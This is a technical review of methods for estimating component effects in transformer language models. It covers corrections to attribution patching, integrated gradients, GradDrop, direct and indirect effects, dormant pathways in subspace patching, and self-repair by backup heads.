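$$\frac{d^2 m}{dz^2} = m'\,g''(z) + m''\,\big(g'(z)\big)^2.$$

The first term is the local contribution, which multiplies *g″(z)* by the downstream slope *m′*. Without *m′*, ½*g″(z)*δ² estimates a change in the neuron's output, not in the metric. The slope varies from neuron to neuron, so *g″(z)* alone could correlate poorly with the total curvature even if the downstream network were linear.

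Zhang and Wang's measurements suggest that the local term dominates for neuron inputs. Patching a neuron's input has the same effect as patching its output, but attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% for inputs and 4.3% for outputs in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. Placing the node after the neuron's activation function, as Kramár and colleagues recommend, removes most of the error. The one-step correction then lowers it only slightly, from 4.3% to 4.0% in Pythia-410M.

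The claim is more convincing for attention head outputs. These come after the head's softmax, so any error in their estimates must come from later components. But the experiments did not cover keys and queries, for which saturated attention is the main concern.

The comparisons with earlier fixes do not settle the claim either. Zhang and Wang tested GIM on the five most important heads in 13 model–task pairs, and its error was larger than attribution patching's in 12 of them. GIM is designed for joint changes to several attention scores, so this result does not count against its intended use. Over all heads in Pythia-410M, on 20 prompts, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, while the one-step correction lowered it to 1.0%.

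Zhang and Wang left the method of Kramár and colleagues out of their main comparison but included their own implementation of it in the 20-prompt test, where it lowered the error for heads to 2.9%. They say their version linearises the backward pass through the softmax, which the original correction does not do. The test therefore does not show how well the original query–key correction works on the keys and queries it was made for.

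### Integrated gradients for single nodes

Integrated gradients avoids second derivatives by following the slope along the whole patch. The measured effect is exactly the integral

$$f(a+\delta) - f(a) = \int_0^1 \delta \cdot \nabla f(a + t\delta)\,dt,$$

and the method approximates it by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. The version for nodes in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten steps and replaces activations with zero instead of a corrupted value. At each step, it sets the activation to the intermediate value, recomputes the metric and runs a backward pass.

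The accuracy of the estimate depends on where along the path the gradients are taken. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) divides the path into *T* equal intervals and takes the gradient in the middle of each, where the original implementation took it at the end. With the same number of gradients, the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*² instead of 1/*T*. For example, when the attention score moves from −6 to 2, the true change is 0.88. Four gradients at the ends of the intervals give an estimate of 0.96, and four in the middle give 0.89.

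Zhang and Wang compared integrated gradients with the multi-step correction on nine tasks, allowing each method ten backward passes per head. They found the multi-step correction significantly better on two tasks, by 0.34 and 0.22 percentage points, and no significant difference on the other seven. There is little reason to prefer one over the other when both are practical.

Both should approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows, so some of the results are puzzling. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients and the five-step correction had nearly the same error, 40.57% and 40.66%, but both were far from the measured effects. The metric may change very abruptly somewhere along these patches, or the estimates and the reference measurements may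 differ for some reason other than curvature.

### Isolated and joint corrections

Integrated gradients can vary one node at a time or all nodes together. Estimating the effect of patching one head requires varying that head alone, so each head needs its own series of runs. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task and call it infeasible. Activation patching gives the exact effects with only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so for isolated nodes, integrated gradients takes more compute than the measurement it approximates.

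Moving all nodes at once takes only ten forward and backward passes in total. Each gradient comes from a run in which every other node has also moved, so the scores include interactions between nodes. The method also gives scores for edges.

The Hessian correction involves the same choice. Zhang and Wang describe obtaining the corrections for all components from one joint Hessian-vector product, and cite this as the reason why their method scales to large models. However, node *i*'s share of the joint product is

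$$\delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

The correction for patching node *i* alone includes only the first term. The other terms describe how node *i*'s effect changes when other nodes change too.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) show in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that these extra terms can be large. On the indirect-object task in Qwen3-8B, they compared each head's own curvature with the combined size (the root of the sum of squares) of its interactions with the other heads. The interactions were typically 5.8 times as large with 32 heads included and 77 times as large with all 1,152. Giving each node's change a random sign makes the interactions cancel on average, but averaging over only a few draws still leaves a lot of noise.

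Computing a separate product for each node avoids the problem but is slow. Zhang and colleagues timed several methods on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer. The table gives their results for the indirect-object task. The error shown is the sum of a layer's absolute errors divided by the sum of its absolute effects.

| Method | Neurons corrected or measured per layer | Error | Seconds per layer |
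|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | none | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| One-step correction | 256 | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction | 256 | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 256 | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Guided-AP | 256 measured, the rest shifted | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Activation patching | 14,336 | 0 | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring the exact effects of all 14,336. Timings depend on the implementation, and ordinary patches benefit from running many in one batch. Still, the result removes much of the reason to use multi-step corrections on isolated nodes when a researcher can run the patches themselves.

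### One gradient at the midpoint

A single gradient can also remove the quadratic term if it is taken halfway along the patch. The two ends are equally far from the midpoint in opposite directions, so the quadratic term contributes the same amount at both and cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. The error then starts with the third-order term. In the attention example, the midpoint estimate is 0.84 in one direction and −0.84 in the other, close to the true 0.88 and −0.88. For an isolated node inside the network, however, this estimate requires a forward and a backward pass with the node set to its halfway value, which is again more computation than an exact patch.

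Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, tested the idea in the final residual stream at the last position. Only the final normalisation and the logit computation come after this point, so patching the whole stream there reproduces the other prompt's output exactly, and the true effect is known. They used each prompt pair in both directions. Averaging the ordinary attribution scores over the two directions, with signs matched, is equivalent to averaging the slopes at the two ends of the path, which also removes the quadratic term.

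Both estimates then have third-order errors. If *g* is the metric along the path from one activation to the other, the errors are approximately *g‴*/12 for the average of the two ends and −*g‴*/24 for the midpoint, so the midpoint error should be half as large and have the opposite sign. In 13 models, the signs were opposite in 880 of the 882 cases where neither error was zero, and the median ratio was −0.52. Tanyel and Ayvaz left out Gemma-2-9B, which limits its logits with an extra nonlinear function, after seeing that the approximation was less accurate there. The midpoint should have a clearer advantage on prompt pairs used in only one direction, but the ordinary estimate was significantly closer in one task for each Llama model.

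Averaging the noising and denoising estimates can help, as the earlier example with the metric $a_1^2 + a_2$ shows. The estimates were −3 for noising and 1 for denoising. Reversing the sign of the denoising estimate and averaging gives −2, the exact noising effect. This works because the rest of the model is the same in both runs. In a real network, noising and denoising usually leave the other nodes in different states, so the two gradients are of different functions and their average may not match either effect.

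### Learning corrections from a few exact patches

Zhang and colleagues propose Guided-AP, which measures a few nodes exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates for other nodes. This works if the errors follow a pattern, and Zhang and colleagues found two such patterns. On a single prompt, the errors for many neurons in a layer tend to have the same sign. Across prompts for the same task, the error for a given attention head tends to recur.

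For a single prompt, the procedure is:

1. Compute attribution scores for all the neurons in a layer and divide the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their scores.
2. Measure 64 neurons with activation patching, choosing eight at random from each group.
3. Subtract the attribution score from the measured effect for each of these neurons, and take the median difference.
4. Measure the 192 remaining neurons with the largest scores.
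5. Keep the exact effects for all 256 measured neurons, and add the median difference to every other score.

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with using the same time to measure the neurons with the largest scores exactly, leaving the other estimates unchanged. In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on the indirect-object task, 26% lower on factual recall and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. The sample used to calculate the shift needs to be random. When they instead used the neurons with the largest scores, the error rose in eight of nine settings, because those neurons' errors were not typical of the rest.

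The shift mainly improves estimates of the many small effects. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the shift adds little for a researcher who only needs a shortlist. It is more useful for estimating the effects of a whole layer accurately.

Zhang and colleagues also used Guided-AP to correct each head's average effect over many prompts. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts, calculated the average attribution error for each measured head, and added it to that head's average attribution score on 100 new prompts. For factual recall, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using the average effects measured on the calibration prompts as the estimates instead gave errors 5.8 to 14.9 times as large as those with the corrections, so attribution's errors carried over to new prompts better than the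 measured effects did.

The method recovers the compute used for calibration only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the learned corrections increased the error of the averages by 52% instead of reducing it. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because on each calibration prompt they had favoured heads with large attribution scores. A head's error may be different on prompts where it scores high, so a correction averaged over those prompts can be wrong for the whole set.

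## Why one node score combines several pathways

A node's effect is one total over every pathway from the node to the output. Better attribution patching estimates get closer to that total, but even an exact measurement doesn't separate the pathways. Two nodes with the same effect can therefore have quite different roles, and a node with strong but opposing influences can have an effect near zero.

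### Total, direct and indirect effects

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, explain total, direct and indirect effects with three nodes. Node *A* feeds into *B* and *C*, and *C* also feeds into *B*. To measure the total effect of *A* on *B*, the experimenter replaces *A*'s activation and lets *C* recompute. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes only the value that *B* receives from *A*, while *C* still receives the original. The indirect effect is the part that reaches *B* through *C*.

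If *C* = *cA* and *B* = *aA* + *bC*, raising *A* by 1 changes *B* by

$$\underbrace{a}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{bc}_{\text{indirect}},$$

and activation patching gives only the sum. In a nonlinear model, some of the total may also depend on both routes at once.

A transformer has far more than two routes, because a change in a node's output can pass through any later layer or skip it along the residual stream. Even if each layer counts as a single step, a head in the first of GPT-2 small's 12 layers can reach the output through 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of the 11 later layers. The direct effect travels along the one route that skips them all. Nodes at earlier token positions have no direct effect on the next word, because the model computes its prediction from the last position.

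Lieberum and colleagues compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions, where the model has to output the letter of the right answer. One run gives the direct effects of all components, because the logits are a sum of the components' contributions when the final normalisation factor is held fixed. Over 128 prompts, 45 nodes (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effects on the correct letter.

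When they patched these 45 nodes one at a time, the total effects only loosely matched the direct effects. The two nodes with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation but suggested that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong. The fixed normalisation factor could also contribute. The two measurements are also not quite comparable, because the direct effect reflects a node's whole output on one prompt, while patching reflects how that output differs between two prompts.

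Head 18 in layer 24 showed the opposite pattern, with a total effect far above its direct effect. It moves information from the text of the correct answer to the final position, where later heads use it in their queries to find the matching letter. Ranking heads by direct effect would therefore greatly underestimate its importance.

### Two networks with the same node effects

Suppose an input *X* is 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt. In network one, *A* and *B* both copy *X*, and the output *Y* is *A* + *B*. In network two, *A* copies *X*, *B* copies *A*, and *Y* is *B* + *X*. The table gives the change in *Y* from each intervention on the clean run.

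| | Network one | Network two |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | *A* = *X*, *B* = *X*, *Y* = *A* + *B* | *A* = *X*, *B* = *A*, *Y* = *X* + *B* |
| Change *X* | 2 | 2 |
| Patch *A* | 1 | 1 |
| Patch *B* | 1 | 1 |
| Patch *A*, keep *B* at its clean value | 1 | 0 |
| Patch *A* and *B* together | 2 | 1 |

The total effect of *X* and both node effects are the same in the two networks, but *A* acts directly on *Y* in network one and only through *B* in network two. Attribution patching can't distinguish the networks either, because both networks are linear and its scores therefore equal the node effects exactly.

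The node effects also add up to 2, the total effect of *X*, in both networks. In network one, the sum correctly shows where the change comes from. In network two, the match is a coincidence, because the sum counts the route through *A* and *B* twice and leaves out the direct route from *X* to *Y*.

Keeping *B* at its clean value while patching *A* cuts the edge from *A* to *B*. This makes no difference in network one, which lacks that edge, but removes *A*'s whole effect in network two. Patching both nodes together also distinguishes the networks. In network two, patching *A* already changes *B*, so patching *B* as well adds nothing.

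Cutting the edge between two nodes is a more reliable test of whether one acts through the other than restoring them separately and together. Suppose *A* and *B* are parallel nodes and either one is enough to produce the output. In a corrupted run, restoring *A*, *B* or both raises the output by 1, just as it does when *A* acts through *B*. If the experimenter restores *A* but keeps *B* corrupted, the output still rises by 1 when the nodes are parallel, but does not rise when *A* acts through *B*.

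### Mediation, amplification and calibration

Heimersheim and Nanda similarly distinguish mediation, amplification and calibration. In mediation, *A* affects the output *C* through *B*. In amplification, *A* affects *C* directly, and *B* reads from *A* and strengthens the signal. Calibration is the same except that *B* cancels some of the signal. They point out that these structures look identical when whole components are patched. Path patching can distinguish them, because only amplification and calibration involve a direct connection from *A* to *C*.

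In the simplest cases, the sizes of the node effects give a clue to the pathways. Suppose *A* rises by 1 and we measure the effects on *C*. If *B* = *A* and *C* = *B*, both *A* and *B* have an effect of 1. If *B* = 0.5*A* and *C* = *A* + *B*, the effect of *A* is 1.5 and the effect of *B* is 0.5. If *B* = −0.5*A* and *C* is still *A* + *B*, the effects are 0.5 and −0.5.

This clue disappears when *B* has other inputs that differ between the prompts, and nearly every node in a transformer does. Suppose *B* = 1.5*A* − *X*, where *X* also rises by 1, and *C* = *B*. Patching *A* changes *C* by 1.5 and patching *B* changes it by 0.5. These are the same scores as in the amplification example, although *A* now acts only through *B*.

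The difference matters to a researcher who wants to block *A*'s influence. Freezing *B* blocks all of it in the mediation example but only a third in the amplification example.

### How cancellation hides a node

Kramár and colleagues identified two main sources of false negatives, saturation and cancellation. In cancellation, a node's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes.

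Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If attribution patching gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the indirect effect becomes −0.9975 and the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value. Underestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% would give a total of 0.0975, about twice the true value.

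The relative error in the total equals the relative error in the indirect effect times the ratio of the indirect effect to the total. That ratio is 19 here, so a 5% error in the indirect effect becomes a 95% error in the total. If the indirect effect were +0.95, the same error would change the total by only about 2%. Errors are more likely in the indirect effect because it passes through later softmaxes and activation functions, whereas the direct effect passes only through the final normalisation and the metric.

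Cancellation can hide even a node with a large total effect if the opposing parts are larger still. If the direct effect is +20 and the indirect effect is −19, the total is 1, which may be among the largest in the model. The same 5% error reduces the estimate to 0.05. Taking absolute values before averaging over prompts does not help, because the cancellation happens within the score for a single prompt pair.

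Activation patching measures the total effect correctly in all these cases, but it cannot distinguish a node whose strong effects cancel from one that barely affects the output. Effects can cancel, for example, when later components compensate for the change.

### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by removing one layer at a time from the backward pass. They call the method GradDrop, short for gradient dropout. For one prompt pair, the procedure is:

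1. Run the model on both prompts and cache the activations, as in attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer ℓ and run a backward pass from the metric, setting the gradient to zero at the output that layer ℓ adds to the residual stream. The gradient still flows past the layer along the stream.
3. For every node, multiply the change in activation by this modified gradient and add up the products. This gives the score $\hat{I}_\ell(n)$.
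4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the model's *L* layers.
5. Add up the absolute values of each node's *L* scores and divide by *L* − 1:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_\ell(n)\big|.$$

Zeroing the gradient treats layer ℓ as if it kept its clean output whatever happened before it. The gradient at a node is a sum over all routes to the metric, and zeroing it at layer ℓ removes exactly the routes that pass through that layer. In the pass where ℓ is the node's own layer, the node's score is zero. A node with only a direct effect therefore gets *L* − 1 equal scores and one zero, and dividing by *L* − 1 gives the size of its ordinary attribution score.

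In a model with 36 layers, such as Pythia-12B, the node with an estimated total of 0.0025 might have its whole indirect effect pass through one later layer. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect, 1.00. Dropping the node's own layer gives zero, and each of the other 34 passes gives 0.0025. The sum is 1.085, and dividing by 35 gives 0.031. That is below the true effect of 0.05 but 12 times the ordinary score, so the node has a much better chance of reaching the shortlist.

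GradDrop should rarely push other nodes far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues argue that most node effects depend on only a few later layers, so dropping any other layer leaves the score unchanged. If five later layers out of 36 matter, a node keeps at least 30/35, or 86%, of its ordinary score. A score can rise sharply only if the effects along different routes largely cancel, and Kramár and colleagues consider a rise of more than threefold generally unlikely.

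The method adds one backward pass for each of the model's *L* layers to attribution patching. Reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of (*L* + 1)/2 backward passes, or 18.5 for Pythia-12B. That takes about as long as 37 forward passes, compared with about four for attribution patching alone.

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B, using the prompt pair about Barcelona and Beijing, and found that it greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives. To check whether cancellation had caused these false negatives, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. Three of the neurons that GradDrop recovered had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0 over all neurons and 0.77 over those with any direct effect.

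A ratio above 1 means that the indirect effect opposes the direct one. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a ratio of 5.35 means that overestimating the indirect effect by 23% would reduce the estimated total to zero. With a ratio of 12.2, a 9% overestimate would be enough.

The neuron with a ratio of 0 does not fit this explanation, because it has no direct effect for the indirect effect to cancel. Its indirect effects may instead cancel each other, for example +3 through one later layer and −2 through another. GradDrop would separate these too, but the ratio of direct to total effect cannot show them. Attribution patching may also have badly misestimated the effect through one layer, so that dropping that layer raised the score without any real cancellation. The direct evidence for cancellation therefore comes from two neurons on one prompt pair.

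Two effects cancel only when they are nearly equal in size, so cancellation depends heavily on the prompts. A node that scores near zero on one prompt pair will often score higher on others. Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helps less when they average over many pairs, and they recommend it mainly for studying a single pair.

### Patching part of a node can activate a dormant pathway

Opposing effects can also exist inside a single node. Many researchers think that models represent features as directions in activation space, so they patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. For a unit vector *v*, the patched activation is

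$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{clean}} + \big((a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, produces the intended change in the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

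Their example is a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, the three hidden units are $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. $h_2$ is connected to the output but dormant, because it is zero for every input. Only $h_3$ passes the input to the output.

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
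| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches make the output 5, but the diagonal patch does so without changing $h_3$. It uses the difference between the inputs in $h_1$ to set $h_2$ to 2, a value that $h_2$ never takes on any real input.

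We can also describe this as cancellation. Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ together as one component changes it by (4, 0), which has no effect on the output. But (4, 0) is the sum of (2, 2), which raises the output by 4, and (2, −2), which lowers it by 4. The diagonal patch applies only the (2, 2) change.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to learn two directions that encode which name comes first, one in the MLP's neuron activations and one in the residual stream. Both were at the last token in layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations are disconnected from the rest of the model. The researchers split the learned direction into a connected and a disconnected part and patched each separately. The table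 gives the average percentage by which the logit difference fell. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Connected part of the direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part of the direction | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, patching the learned direction had a large effect, although patching the whole activation had almost none. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of that effect. In the residual stream, removing that part made little difference. There, "disconnected" means only that the name movers' queries do not read it, so it can still have some effect.

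Makelov and colleagues expect dormant pathways wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal passing between them, so its neurons vary with that signal, and its output matrix can usually write the same signal back. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report finding a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. An effect from patching such a direction is therefore weak evidence that the MLP learned anything about the task.

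### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so nearly any useful direction will have a disconnected part. They would regard a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure in the network.

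They also argue that the test based on removing the disconnected part rejects good directions. In the toy network, the connected part of the $h_3$ direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which removes 80% of the effect. However, the patch is smaller because the vector is shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues patch along unit vectors, and rescaling this vector to length 1 gives an output of 5. The diagonal direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because this network has only one connected direction and patching along it always reproduces the full change. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden units would make the diagonal direction the faithful one.

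The objections to the experiments are partly convincing. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half while the probability of the right answer barely moves, from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 small starts with an average logit difference of about 3.5 on this task, so a fall of 46.7% reduces the odds of the right name from about 33:1 to roughly 6:1, a substantial effect for one component.

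Their criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may have found a direction that only produces that answer. In the conference version, they acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

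Wu and colleagues add that ordinary activation patching can create similar situations. Suppose *A* = *X*, *B* = −*X* and *Y* = *A* + *B* + *X*. When *X* rises by 1, the contributions of *A* and *B* cancel, but patching either node alone changes *Y* by 1, in opposite directions for *A* and *B*. Both node effects are correct, but they are measured in states where *A* and *B* no longer cancel, which the network never produces by itself.

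*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions produce activations unlike the model's normal ones. These departures are harmless for some claims, but they can also activate hidden pathways and trigger otherwise dormant behaviour. The paper proposes penalising the departures while training the intervention. This has worked only in simple settings, and the paper offers no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

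Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. If an experimenter splits an activation into perpendicular parts and patches each separately, their effects add up, to first order, to the effect of the full patch. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the MLP experiment, patching the learned direction scored 46.7% and patching the whole activation scored −8%, so the rest must contribute about −55 percentage points.

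This comparison misses some dormant pathways. In the toy network, the diagonal patch has exactly the same effect as patching all three hidden units. Patching a direction that isn't dormant can also have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. They cite other evidence for this direction, including that the S-inhibition heads write to it.

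Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, because no signal can bypass it within a layer. But later attention heads can still read from other token positions, so patching the stream at one position leaves other routes open. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 residual-stream locations, across six models, where patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect. At 4,300 of them, DAS still found a direction that did have a significant positive effect when patched. Most of these effects were small. Freezing the later attention weights removed 75% of their sum, so the learned patches had mostly worked by changing where later heads attend.

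## Components that compensate for each other

A node that does important work can have almost no measured effect because other nodes make up for its loss. The standard example is the name movers in GPT-2 small, which write the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Nanda distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In parallel redundancy, several nodes do the same job at once, and none changes when another is lost. In serial redundancy, a later node does nothing relevant until an earlier one fails, and then takes over. Mueller calls these overdetermination and preemption, respectively, which are terms from the literature on causality.

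Suppose node *A* is 3 on the clean prompt. In the parallel network, *B* is also 3, and the output is *A* + *B*, capped at 3. In the serial network, *B* = 0.9(3 − *A*), which is 0 when *A* is 3, and the output is *A* + *B*. Both networks output 3. The table shows how the output changes when an experimenter sets nodes to 0.

| Intervention | Parallel | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Remove *A* | 0 | −0.3 |
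| Remove *B* | 0 | 0 |
| Remove *A* and *B* | −3 | −3 |
| Remove *A*, keep *B* at its clean value | 0 | −3 |

Removing one node at a time has almost no effect in either network. Removing *A* while keeping *B* at its clean value distinguishes them, because only the serial network's *B* changes when *A* is removed.

Nanda considers parallel redundancy easy to handle and serial redundancy much harder. This is true when the parallel nodes' contributions add, but not when either node alone is enough, as in the parallel network here.

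### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the eight backup heads by disabling the name movers and repeating their search for heads that directly affect the logits. In the intact model, four of the eight resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. These behaviors are more varied than one would expect from a dedicated backup system, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found that some of these heads have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are disabled.

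The search succeeded because Wang and colleagues already knew which heads to disable together. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, so trying them all would take far more runs than patching each head once.

The discovery also led Wang and colleagues to add a test called completeness. A circuit is complete if, after any set of its heads is removed, it performs about as well as the full model without those heads. A circuit that lacks the backup heads can match the intact model but fail this test, because removing the name movers breaks the circuit but not the full model. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It matched the model's performance about as well as the full circuit did, but removing random sets of heads readily showed that it was incomplete.

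### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in a 32-layer version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. They compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

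For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output also removes information that later layers use. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every later layer's direct effect before and after the replacement. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

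Late MLPs also contributed to the recovery. They lower the top answer's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promotes the answer was missing. When the experimenters ablated middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the response followed the size of the loss most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

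These results concern whole attention layers, which are large nodes, and a single kind of task.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the comparison for single attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined self-repair as

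$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect on the correct next token. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses all of it but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the logit rose after the ablation.

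Some of the repair needs no response from any head or neuron. If *S* and *S′* are the final normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and nothing else in the model responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything left in the stream. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, *S*/*S′*, is 1.02. The 2% rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit, offsetting more than half of the 0.51 lost with the head, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

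Rushing and Nanda checked this on one head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They also give 30% as the share of self-repair that normalisation explains, which is a different quantity, and they warn that the figure is only rough.

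They attribute much of the rest to what they call anti-erasure. Suppose an early node adds 1 to a logit and a later node responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the early node also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other node has replaced the early node's contribution. A few neurons in the last MLP often accounted for much of this response, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

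### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Compensation persists in newer models, but it may restore less in larger ones. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested this on the indirect-object task in six Pythia models. They zeroed or weakened heads that retrieve the right name until the heads' direct contribution fell by about 0.8 logits, then measured what offset the loss. The table gives the results for four of the models, in logits.

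| Model | Direct contribution removed | Offset by weaker suppression | Offset by other heads | Offset by MLPs | Offset by normalisation | Remaining fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

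The two smallest models did slightly better after the damage than before it, while the largest recovered about a third of the loss. Suppression heads lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict. They subtract about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the 12B model has less suppression to remove.

The 12B model still had backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 of them at their clean outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.88 instead of 0.58. Other heads may respond in the opposite direction and hide the backup heads' contribution in the total, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. They also found self-repair in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B.

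In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that components that seem to repair an ablation were already opposing the ablated components beforehand. They asked four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then changed these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on the matching false one, or the reverse. Most of the later components responded in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure should respond abruptly. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 reliably opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two further steps fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

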